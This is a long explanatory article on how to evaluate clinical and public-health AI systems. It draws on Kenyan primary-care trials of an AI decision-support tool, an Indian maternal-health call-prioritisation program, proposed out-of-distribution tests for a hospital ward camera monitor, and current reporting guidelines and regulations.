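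The adjustment could reverse the direction because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 of the 1,489 patients saw a clinician with the tool, compared with 90 of the 675 at the Pipeline clinic. If Zimmerman's patients recovered less well for other reasons, the raw rates would make the tool look worse than it was. Either way, the result is fragile, because there were only 196 failures in total and the researchers lost contact with 61 patients in the AI group but 29 in the control group.

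The trial's planners had assumed that the tool would halve the failure rate, so the trial could reliably detect only a large effect. Detecting a modest effect on rare events such as hospitalisation would take more than 100,000 patients. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) describes the general dilemma that outcomes researchers can clearly attribute to a model often matter less to patients than outcomes such as death, which have many other causes.

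Clinicians with the tool produced better notes, with more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans. The University of Birmingham's headline, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, covers only these improvements. A health agency that reads only the headline might not realise that the trial's main outcome showed no significant difference.

The two Penda studies may also differ because the second offered no extra incentives to use the tool. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial and rated 92% as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but clinicians fully followed the advice in only 19.5% of these cases. The experts considered the clinician's response unjustified in 716 cases, and in at least 521 of these the clinician had followed the advice only partly or not at all. Many clinicians in the control group had also probably used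 an earlier version of AI Consult, and anything they learned from it would have narrowed the difference between the groups.

### Harmful advice that followed the guidelines

An independent panel of trained physicians had already reviewed that earlier version. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), the panel examined 1,469 consultations from July to September 2024. The physicians judged that 1,455 of the model's responses (99%) fully or mostly agreed with local clinical guidelines. They also found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 responses (7.8%), most often an inappropriate drug.

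Only 14 responses disagreed with the guidelines, so at least 101 of the 115 harmful ones agreed with them. If testers had defined a violation as disagreeing with the guidelines, they would have reported a 1% violation rate and missed most of the harmful advice. The same could happen with ethical norms, since a response can comply with every rule and still be bad for the patient.

The review also found that harmful recommendations appeared in the final notes in 67 of 115 cases (58%), whereas clinicians acted on beneficial advice in only 22% of cases. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful guidance. But they also re-examined the 37 most serious cases and found that most involved omissions, such as the model endorsing a wrong treatment already in the notes. Clinicians could follow such advice by leaving the plan alone, while following good advice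 usually meant changing it. The difference may therefore reflect a reluctance to change plans more than a preference for bad advice.

### Silent trials

Penda's software also had a shadow mode, which works like a silent trial. For clinicians without access to AI Consult, it logged the model's responses without showing them. Managers needed this baseline to learn that clinicians who saw the red alerts at first behaved almost as if they hadn't seen them.

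A hospital would normally run a silent trial before launch. For the ward camera, engineers would log every alarm the system would have raised over several weeks. Nurses or independent reviewers would record falls and glove use without seeing the log. The hospital would then compare the two records to get a realistic count of false alarms per day.

A silent trial would not show how staff adapt. During the first Penda study, the share of visits in which the AI group initially triggered a red alert fell from 45% to 35%, apparently because clinicians learned to avoid the mistakes that triggered alerts. They could not have learned this in a silent trial, because they would not have seen the alerts. Penda also found, by sitting in on consultations, that responses had become too slow to be useful when many clinicians used the tool at once. A silent trial covering all the clinics might have revealed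 the delay earlier, but not how much it bothered staff.

Hiding the output does not remove the questions of consent and privacy either. The hospital must also decide what to do if the log shows a patient lying on the floor unattended. If someone monitors the log and calls for help, the trial is no longer fully silent, but if nobody does, the hospital fails to use information it has that could have helped the patient.

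### Choosing which mothers to call

The studies so far concern advice about one patient at a time. Public health programmes also have to decide who gets a scarce service. ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit, sends automated health messages by phone to pregnant women and new mothers from low-income communities. Health workers can also call women who are likely to drop out, but there are far too few to call everyone, so a computer program chooses whom they call.

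Behari, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision-Language Model (DLM) for Dynamic Restless Multi-Armed Bandit Tasks*, describe how the program works. Each woman $n$ is in one of two states. She is engaged ($s_n=1$) if she listens to a message for more than 30 seconds, and otherwise not engaged ($s_n=0$). Her state can change whether or not she gets a call, which is why researchers call the problem "restless". In simplified form, the program chooses calls to achieve

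$$\max\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \beta^t\sum_n R(s_{n,t})\Big]\quad\text{with at most } B \text{ calls in each period}$$

Here $R$ is the reward for a woman's state, and $\beta$ is a number below 1 that makes later periods count less. In the version ARMMAN uses, $R(s)=s$, so every engaged woman counts equally.

A program that values each woman's listening equally may still not give women an equal chance of a call. Suppose a call raises the chance of listening by 20 percentage points for women with their own phone and by 10 points for women who share their husband's (invented figures). To maximize listeners with 100 calls, the program would call only women with their own phone, gaining 20 listeners on average, compared with 15 if it split the calls equally between the groups. Deciding whether five extra listeners justify giving no calls to women who share a phone requires a judgment about fairness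 as well as a count of listeners.

Behari and colleagues cite earlier work in which such programs reduced drops in engagement by about 30% in real use. This is encouraging evidence that the method works outside a simulation, but the outcome measured was listening to messages, not the health of mothers or babies. A trial that randomly assigned women to the program's call list or the usual one could also measure fairness by comparing calls and engagement across levels of income, education and phone access.

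Their own proposal would let officials change the program's priorities in plain English. A language model turns an instruction into a new reward function. For an instruction to favour older mothers, the function written by people was

$$R=0.1\,s+2\,s\times(\text{oldest age group})$$

An engaged woman in the oldest group then counts for 2.1 and any other engaged woman for 0.1, a ratio of 21 to 1. A public health agency would have to justify that ratio to the women who get fewer calls because of it.

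The researchers tested 16 instructions in a simulation based on data from 7,668 mothers. On a scale where random calls score 0 and the rewards written by people score 1, the language model's rewards averaged 0.93, compared with 0.57 for ARMMAN's equal weights. But the model did not always correctly identify who should have priority. One instruction concerned "technically challenged" women, meaning those who depend on a husband's or family phone. On average, only about 6% of the features the model chose were the intended ones. Its performance was still reasonable, perhaps because the features it chose were correlated with the right ones. In another region that correlation might be absent, and the calls could go to the wrong women.

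Behari and colleagues say that any real-world use would first require comprehensive field testing and ethical approval. They suggest that future studies include fairness guarantees.

### Health outcomes and ethical outcomes

Most of these studies followed ethical rules without treating ethics as something to measure.

| Study | Main outcomes | Consent and privacy | Evidence on fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
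| Bean and colleagues | Errors by members of the public | Participants gave informed consent | Results broken down by sex |
| Korom and colleagues | Errors in notes, use of the tool, patients' reports of recovery | Patients had signed the clinics' general consent form | Not one of the study's three main areas |
| Agweyu and colleagues (trial) | Treatment failure, quality of notes, satisfaction | Patients gave written consent and knew that clinicians might use AI | No sign that the effect differed by age or sex |
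| Agweyu and colleagues (safety review) | Harmful advice and clinicians' responses | Excluded patients who had opted out of research | Rates of harmful advice by age group |
| Behari and colleagues | Simulated engagement | Anonymised data | Simulated engagement in priority groups |

Consent and the removal of names from the data were conditions for doing the clinic studies. The researchers did not test whether patients understood that a language model would process their notes, or measure how many would have refused if refusing had been easy. The trial did record a failure of consent in 570 encounters (5.4%), where the clinician had not agreed to take part.

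The evidence on fairness is weak. The trial had only 196 treatment failures across five age groups, so it could easily have missed a difference in effect between them. None of the studies measured how the model handled decisions that reasonable people disagree about, such as whether to break a patient's confidentiality to protect a partner from infection. A reduction in prescribing errors does not show how a tool would handle such a case.

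Zhou and colleagues argue that finding harmful content is only the first step, because its consequences depend on the health issue and the people affected. For example, a chatbot's suggestion to discuss a problem with a partner may be harmless in most conversations but dangerous if the partner is violent.

### Monitoring after launch

Monitoring can cover far more cases than a trial. Penda's managers could view the inputs and outputs of more than 8,000 model calls a day, and they reviewed any case in which a patient had an adverse event. During the first study, they found no case in which the model's advice had actively caused harm. In the later trial, independent reviewers attributed none of the 33 serious adverse events to the tool.

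This is reassuring evidence against frequent, serious harm. But by the rule of three, finding no attributable events among 4,693 patients is consistent with a true rate of up to about one in 1,560. Penda records over 1,000 visits a day, so if all of these resembled the trial visits, there could be as many as 230 such events a year.

Incident reports miss violations that do not lead to a visible injury. In the 2024 safety review, harmful advice reached the final notes of 67 patients, but follow-up found no resulting harm. A register of injuries would have shown zero. The number of reports also depends on whether anyone notices and reports the problem. If $N$ violations occur, people notice a share $d$ of them and report a share $r$ of those they notice, the expected number of reports is

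$$N\times d\times r$$

Suppose, using invented figures, that a ward's camera system causes 200 privacy violations a year, and that staff notice 30% of them and report 20% of those they notice. The hospital would receive 12 reports. If it then trained staff to recognise such violations, reports could double even if the number of violations stayed the same or fell.

Ethical violations are especially easy to miss because the person affected often cannot know about them. Patients in the Kenyan trial never saw the tool's screen, so they could not tell whether its advice had influenced their treatment. A mother who gets no call does not know that a program selected someone else. Staff may also hesitate to report a violation they were partly responsible for.

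A hospital can estimate the undercount by auditing a random sample of cases. If the audit finds 40 violations and staff had reported four of them, the reporting rate is about 10%, so a total of 12 reports would suggest about 120 violations. With such small numbers, the true total could plausibly be anywhere from 50 to over 400, but this range is still more informative than the 12 reports alone.

Violation rates also depend on the auditors' standards. Penda's own staff had audited 100 early responses from the first version of AI Consult and found no unsafe responses among the 99 they could assess. If 7.8% of responses had really been harmful, as the later panel judged, the chance of finding none would be about 0.03%. Counting only the 2.5% that the panel considered major concerns raises that chance to about 8%. The two groups therefore probably disagreed mainly about minor harms. A hospital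 needs to define what counts as harm before it compares one year's violation rate with the next.

Hospitals and developers may have little reason to do this work. Kenya's medical device regulator decided that AI Consult was outside its remit. In their safety review, Agweyu and colleagues recommend continuous monitoring, as for new drugs, but doubt that developers and health services will accept the extra burden unless regulators require it.

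## Which out-of-distribution tests would support the claim

Researchers could test whether a model's ethical reasoning carries over to new public health settings by using cases that differ from the training data in the ways that real services do. For example, a ward monitor might analyse camera footage and flag falls and hygiene breaches, such as touching a patient without gloves. It would recommend one of four responses: call a nurse now, remind the staff member later, do nothing, or ask the nurse in charge to decide. The thresholds and counts proposed here are illustrations, and a hospital would set its own according to how much harm each error does.

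*When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) lists five things that must match between a test and the intended use: the object tested, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period. Wherever they differ, someone has to supply evidence that the difference does not undermine the conclusion. For the ward monitor, the object is the whole installation, including the cameras, the model version, the list of rules and the alarm settings. A rule for including cases, such as "every contact between staff and patients on adult wards", defines the population. Each episode counts as one case, however many clips show it. Engineers can use data from some hospitals to choose the settings, but the final test needs data they have not seen, from other hospitals.

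### New hospitals, cameras and patients

To test the monitor at new sites, the team holds out ten hospitals that supplied no training data. Some of them should have different cameras, ceiling heights or night lighting from the training hospitals. The monitor runs silently at each hospital for several weeks. Two reviewers then label a mixture of clips that triggered alarms and randomly chosen stretches of footage, without knowing which is which. The random footage can reveal falls that the monitor missed, and incident reports and call-bell records help to find more of them.

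For each hospital, the team reports the share of falls and breaches the monitor missed and the number of false alarms per day. One hospital above the agreed limit counts against the claim, even if the average is good. To find out whether the equipment caused the errors, engineers can mount the old type of camera beside the new one, over the same beds, for a week.

Some systems need adjusting at each site, as Epic's updated sepsis model did. The test then covers both the system and the adjustment procedure, and the adjustment has to use data separate from the test data. A good result supports a claim only about hospitals that make the same adjustment.

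The team also holds out groups of people, such as wheelchair users, children or patients with dementia, and collects data until each group has enough cases. The labellers should include people who know the group. A physiotherapist, for instance, may recognise that a wheelchair user is moving to the floor on purpose. The team then measures the error rate in each group. If the monitor flagged bare hands more often on staff with darker skin than on colleagues doing the same thing, that would count against the claim whatever the overall error rate, because the hospital might discipline people based on these flags.

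For a language model that gives advice, testing at a new site means using questions from an agency that supplied none of the development data. The questions should come through that agency's own channel, since people write differently in a text message than on a web form. Members of each group should write their own questions from the same set of facts, because a model asked to imitate a dialect may produce a caricature.

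### Ordinary days and outbreaks

To test how well the monitor performs when events occur at their real frequency, reviewers need whole days of unselected footage. They check every alarm and count the false ones per ward per day. If a ward has no false alarms in 30 days, its true rate is probably below 0.1 per day. The hospital might set a limit of one per day, and a rate above that at any site would count against the claim.

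Outbreaks change the frequencies again. When norovirus reaches a ward, staff need gloves and aprons for far more contacts than usual, so the team should reserve at least one outbreak period for the final test.

An agency can test a chatbot on unfiltered questions from an ordinary week, and again on those from a week when one disease dominates the news. It also needs a separate, larger set of crisis questions, since an ordinary week may contain hardly any. For a chatbot, a false alarm means refusing a harmless question or sending a healthy person to an emergency department.

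### Different rules and laws

A test of new norms holds out rules instead of images, so the team can use the same clips twice. Suppose hospital A requires gloves for every contact, while hospital B allows bare hands on intact skin. The team gives the monitor B's rule, which appeared nowhere in its training, and B's infection-control staff label the clips. There are two measures:

- among clips on which the new rule changes the right answer, the share on which the monitor's answer changes too;
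- among all other clips, the share on which its answer stays the same.

The team might require 95% on both. If the monitor still flags bare hands on intact skin, it has learned A's rule but not how to apply a rule it is given. If it stops flagging bare hands on open wounds, it has applied B's exception too widely.

Even a perfect score would show only ethical compliance, because a system that obeys any list of rules will also obey bad rules. The test should therefore include some rules that nobody ought to follow, such as "do not call a nurse for patients who have made complaints". It should also include some that break local law, labelled by a lawyer who practises there. The monitor should refer both kinds of rule to a person. If it obeyed them instead, that would be strong evidence against ethical reasoning.

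Testers can give a language model each jurisdiction's rule in its instructions, such as the age at which a teenager can agree to a vaccination without a parent. But a model given the right document may still use it incorrectly. Reynolds describes how companies advertised legal research tools as free of invented content on the grounds that the tools searched trusted databases. Magesh and colleagues tested two companies' tools and found invented content in the answers to more than 17% of queries.

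### Cases in which the listed rule should give way

Cases in which norms conflict are the most direct test of ethical reasoning. The right answer should be to follow the rule in some cases, depart from it in others, and refer the case to a person in the rest. For example, a nurse who grabs a choking patient with bare hands is right to depart from the glove rule. Referral might be right when a patient wants the camera off while she washes but has fallen in the same place before, because her privacy and safety both matter and there is time to ask someone.

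Real conflicts are rare, so the team would collect them from incident reports at the held-out hospitals and stage the ones that no camera recorded. They would pair each case with a second one that is identical but lacks the fact that overrides the rule. The team must also hold out whole types of conflict. If the training data or the rules mention choking, the test should use something else, such as a patient pulling out a breathing tube.

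Suppose a test has 300 cases of each kind and produces these invented results:

| Right response | Monitor follows the rule | Monitor departs from it | Monitor refers the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the rule | 276 | 3 | 21 |
| Depart from it | 96 | 180 | 24 |
| Refer the case | 120 | 30 | 150 |

The monitor is right in 92% of ordinary cases, but in only 60% of those that call for a departure and 50% of those that call for a referral. On a ward where 98% of cases are ordinary and the rest are split evenly between the other two kinds, its overall accuracy would be 91%. The average would hide the failures, so each row needs its own result. Separate results would also reveal a monitor that refers every case, since it would score 100% in the last row and zero in the others.

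A useful test compares the monitor with a simple program that follows a fixed list of exceptions, such as "gloves before contact, unless someone is choking or bleeding". If the monitor does no better than this program on new types of conflict, the claim that it reasons has little support.

For a language model that advises on quarantine, testers can build paired cases from Childress and colleagues' five conditions. For example, two versions of a case can differ in whether voluntary isolation would stop the outbreak. A model that recommends compulsory quarantine in both versions has failed to apply the necessity condition. Public health staff and people who have been through quarantine can label the cases.

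### Missing and misleading information

Another set of cases leaves out the decisive fact. For example, a curtain may hide whether the person on the floor has fallen or is exercising with a physiotherapist. The team selects real episodes recorded by two cameras, and reviewers label each one using both views. The team tests the monitor on the obstructed view alone, where it should flag the episode for someone to check, and on the full view, where it should classify the episode without help.

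The team measures how often the monitor asks for help when the decisive fact is missing, and how often it asks unnecessarily. If the monitor gave the same confident verdict with and without that fact, this would count against the claim. The tests should also include misleading cases, such as a nurse who is carrying gloves but not wearing them, or a patient record that belongs to someone else.

For a chatbot, testers can start with a question that omits a decisive fact, such as a partner's violence, and have the user reveal it only if the chatbot asks. They then measure how often the chatbot asks and whether its advice changes after the user reveals the fact.

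### Staff behaviour and the passage of time

Staff who helped develop the monitor are poor test subjects, because they know what it can do. A better test randomly assigns wards with new staff to use the monitor or work without it. Assessors who don't know which wards have it record how long fallen patients wait for help, how often patients get infections and how staff treat them. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns against outcomes that are easy to score but miss the quality of interest. The number of alarms nurses acknowledge would be one such outcome.

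The monitor might shorten the wait after a fall but still do harm, because nurses who know that the camera flags bare hands may stop holding the hands of frightened patients. A drop in comforting touch, or no reduction in the wait, would count against the claim. A trial of a chatbot would likewise record what people did after reading its advice and what happened to them.

Separate studies of the model and its users cannot replace such a trial. Reynolds makes the general point that two well-supported results do not automatically combine into a third. Suppose one study finds that the monitor detects 90% of falls, and another finds that nurses reach 90% of patients within five minutes of an alarm. The share of fallen patients who get help in time may be much lower than 81%, the product of the two figures, if the study of nurses took place during the day and most falls happen at night, when fewer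 staff are on duty.

To test the effect of time, the team freezes the installation and tests it on cases from the months after the training data ends. Each month, it labels a random sample of these cases and compares the error rates with the original limits. It also runs a private set of cases after every model update, policy change or change of glove supplier. A rate that drifts above the limit, or an update that reverses correct verdicts, counts against the claim. The limits have to allow for repeated testing, because 12 monthly checks, each with a 5% chance of a false warning, have a 46% chance of producing at least one. For a chatbot, the team should add questions on which official guidance has recently changed and check that the model gives the new advice.

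### How many cases the tests need

If the monitor breaks no norm in about 300 independent cases, the rule of three supports an upper bound of 1% on its violation rate. A bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases. The team needs this many for each hospital and each group it wants to make a claim about. Testing six groups in each of ten hospitals, with 300 cases per combination, would take 18,000 cases, so the team may have to report results by hospital and by group instead of for every combination. Either way, it should report the worst result next to the average.

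Good systems would usually fail if they needed a perfect score at every hospital. The table shows what happens to a monitor with a true violation rate of 0.1% at every hospital when each hospital's result must support a bound of 1%.

| Violations allowed per hospital | Independent cases per hospital | Chance of passing at one hospital | Chance of passing at all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% | 5% |
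| 2 | 628 | 97% | 77% |
| 3 | 773 | 99% | 92% |

In all three designs, a monitor whose true violation rate at a hospital is 1% or more has at most a 5% chance of passing there. A good monitor is more likely to pass the larger tests. The team must choose the number of allowed violations before it sees the results.

Falls are much harder to collect than ungloved contacts. A ward with two falls a month (an invented figure) would take more than 12 years to record 300. With 30 falls from each of the ten hospitals and none missed, the upper bound on the miss rate is about 10% for each hospital and 1% for the average across all ten. The report should state both.

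The number of hospitals also matters. Even if the monitor passes at ten randomly chosen hospitals, it could still fail at up to 26% of similar ones. Lowering that limit to 5% would take passes at 59 out of 59 hospitals. Hospitals that volunteer for a study may also be better staffed than the rest, and testing more volunteer hospitals would not correct for that.

### Scoring disagreements and reasons

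Some of these cases will divide the experts. Each member of the panel should therefore judge each case alone before any discussion, and the team can call a case clear if at least 80% of the panel choose the same response. The panel has to be fairly large. Suppose 60% of all experts would choose one response and 40% another. The team would wrongly call this case clear about 42% of the time with a panel of five, and about 9% of the time with a panel of 15.

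For contested cases, the team can count how often the monitor chooses a response that almost nobody on the panel supports, and how often it refers the case to a person. The report must also give the number of contested cases, because accuracy covers only the clear ones and a team could raise it by labelling difficult cases as contested.

To score the monitor's reasons as well as its verdicts, testers can remove the stated reason from a case and check whether the verdict changes. Suppose the test has 300 emergencies in which staff rightly skip the gloves (all figures here are invented). The monitor does not flag 270 of them, and in 240 of those its output gives the emergency as the reason. When the testers remove the emergency from those 240 cases and run them again, the monitor flags the bare hands in 180. Its verdicts were right in 90% of the original cases, but only 60% had both the right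 verdict and a stated reason that affected it. If the monitor gives no reasons in words, the testers can still remove the emergency and see whether the verdict changes.

People who grade written reasons should not know whether a person or a model wrote them. They should ignore style and mark whether the answer mentions the decisive fact and gives it a sensible weight.

### Why the plan should come first

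Many of these choices affect the result, including what counts as a violation, which groups to report and which days to exclude. Researchers who make them after seeing the data can turn a failure into a pass without being dishonest. If a bad monitor has a 5% chance of passing under each of five independent definitions of a violation, it has about a 23% chance of passing under at least one. Real definitions overlap, so the increase would be smaller.

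The team should therefore register its plan publicly before the final test. The plan should name the model version and the hospitals, define violations and contested cases, and state the limits, the analysis and the results that would count as failure. The excluded afternoon in Junca and Junca shows why the plan should also set rules for excluding data.

After testing, the team should release the result for each case where privacy allows. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that without such data, nobody can work out what produced a score or whether later claims based on it are justified. For the ward monitor, even a table of verdicts and labels without any video would be useful.

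### What guidelines and regulators ask for

Reporting guidelines cover parts of this programme. The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) provides a 27-item checklist for papers on models that predict a diagnosis or a later outcome. Authors should justify their sample size, describe how the test data differ from the training data, and give results with confidence intervals for important groups. They should also state the number and location of the centres and name the ethics committee, which Qi and Zhao did not do for their intensive care recordings.

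However, the checklist covers what authors report, and Collins and colleagues say that it does not prescribe how to evaluate a model. A paper can satisfy the registration item by stating that the study was not registered, and it has to report differences between hospitals only if the researchers examined them. A study of one hospital could therefore follow the whole checklist.

*Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022), known as DECIDE-AI, covers the first small studies in which a system affects real patients, after silent testing and before large trials. It concentrates on safety, usefulness and how people work with the system, so it best fits the tests of staff behaviour. It does not prescribe a study design.

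López Medina, Oliveros-Navarro and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Frameworks for Clinical AI*, reviewed 46 such documents. None met their standard for validation, and human oversight was among the least covered ethical principles, at 24.4%. These figures are only a rough guide, because the review contains errors and inconsistencies. Its text lists one guideline as completely validated, but its table rates the same guideline as "wrong". It also marks TRIPOD+AI as not reporting performance measures, although the TRIPOD+AI checklist requires authors to specify all of them. One of the 46 documents is a manual on writing prompts, which the review itself describes as containing no evaluation framework. The overall finding is still plausible, because most of the documents cover how to report research and few cover how to decide whether to use a system.

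Evaluations have a similar gap. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites a review of 84 papers in which 83% of the evaluations covered technical performance and 30% covered effects on people, but only 15% covered both.

The World Health Organization's guidance covers principles and process. According to *Ethical, legal, and social issues (ELSI) and reporting guidelines of AI research*, its considerations for developers include clarifying a system's objectives, engaging the people it affects and consulting them to define the ethical issues. This would help a team choose norms and labellers, but the guidance doesn't specify how many cases to test or what result is good enough.

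Chassang and colleagues explain that the European Union's AI Act covers all sectors and applies alongside separate laws on medical devices and data protection. Once its rules for high-risk systems take effect, developers will have to test these systems against measures and thresholds defined in advance, and design them so that people can oversee them. The requirement to define thresholds in advance matches the case for registration, although the act lets developers choose the thresholds.

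American rules treat the two kinds of system differently. Congress exempted some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device, but the exemption excludes software that analyses medical images, signals or patterns, according to the law firm Covington in *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026). A monitor that detects falls from video would probably not be exempt, while a language model that advises clinicians in text might be. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued draft guidance for AI devices in general in January 2025. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells in *AI as health care*, the FDA's expectations include validation across representative populations and monitoring for drift after launch. In April 2026, MedTech Dive reported that the agency still planned to finalise the guidance.

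The FDA's newest ideas come closer to the programme described here. Its August 2026 discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, proposes an assessment loosely modelled on how physicians are trained and evaluated, with benchmark tests followed by clinical confirmation (FDA, 2026). Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists the options for confirmation, which range from testing on old patient data and running the device without using its output in care to randomised studies. The tests might check whether a device recognises urgent situations, stays within its purpose and explains uncertainty, according to National Law Review's *Generative AI Is Coming to Medical Devices*. That list does not include recognising when a rule should give way. The FDA's paper is not guidance, or even draft guidance,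 so it imposes no requirements.

### Is this fair to AI, and what does delay cost?

The programme seems to demand more of AI than of people, since no hospital watches a nurse handle 300 emergencies before hiring her. Part of the reason is that a monitor's blind spot affects every hospital that installs the monitor. Another is that a nurse can explain herself to a colleague and can lose her licence if she acts badly.

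The objection is right about the thresholds, though. If nurses working without a monitor would discover only 70% of falls within five minutes, a monitor that raises this to 85% is valuable, even though it misses far more than 1%. The team should measure what staff achieve without the system and set the limits relative to that. Such comparisons need many cases. Suppose nurses handle 10% of cases wrongly. To have an 80% chance of showing that the monitor's error rate is at most 2 percentage points higher, if the two rates are in fact equal, the team would need about 2,800 independent cases each for the nurses and the monitor.

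Testing also delays a system that might help people. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how likely the system is to work and how quickly anyone would notice if it didn't. Suppose a monitor has an 80% chance of preventing two injuries a month and a 20% chance of causing three, perhaps because nurses check on patients less often. During a six-month test, an average of 0.8 × 2 × 6 = 9.6 injuries would occur that the monitor could have prevented. If the harm would otherwise go unnoticed for two years, the test avoids an average of 0.2 × 3 × 24 = 14.4 injuries, so the delay is worthwhile. If good follow-up would reveal the harm within four months, the test avoids only 0.2 × 3 × 4 = 2.4, and the hospital should launch the monitor and watch the results closely. These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that the test result is correct.

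The FDA is asking whether to accept more uncertainty before launch in return for more monitoring afterwards, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). This trade suits harms that people notice quickly much better than breaches of privacy or fairness, which can continue for years without a report. A hospital could therefore switch on the fall alarms early and wait longer before using hygiene flags to judge its staff.

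### Which claim each kind of evidence supports

A hospital that wants to start early can also make a narrower claim. Each claim in the table covers only the model version, rules and period the team tested.

| Evidence | Strongest claim it supports |
|---|---|
| Few violations on held-out items from one dataset | The system complies with these norms on this dataset |
| Verdicts that change with relevant facts and ignore irrelevant ones | It responds to these facts in cases like those in the dataset |
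| Good results at every held-out hospital and in every held-out group | It recognises falls and breaches in similar hospitals and groups |
| Correct use of rules that were absent from training | It can follow new rules of the kinds tested |
| Good results on new types of conflict and on missing information, with reasons that affect the verdicts | It shows some ethical reasoning in the kinds of hard case tested |
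| A successful silent trial on one ward | Its output is accurate enough for a supervised trial on that ward |
| A randomised trial with better outcomes and no loss of privacy, fairness or kindness | It helps in the services that took part |
| All of the above in a random sample of services, with continued checks after launch | It supports ethical decisions in services of this kind |

Not every user has to work through every row. A hospital can test the monitor on its own wards and, if it shows that patients get help sooner, use it there without settling whether the model reasons about ethics. Reynolds calls this replacement, because direct evidence from the place of use replaces the general claim about ability. That evidence does not strengthen the general claim, so the next hospital has to run its own test or find evidence from services like its own.
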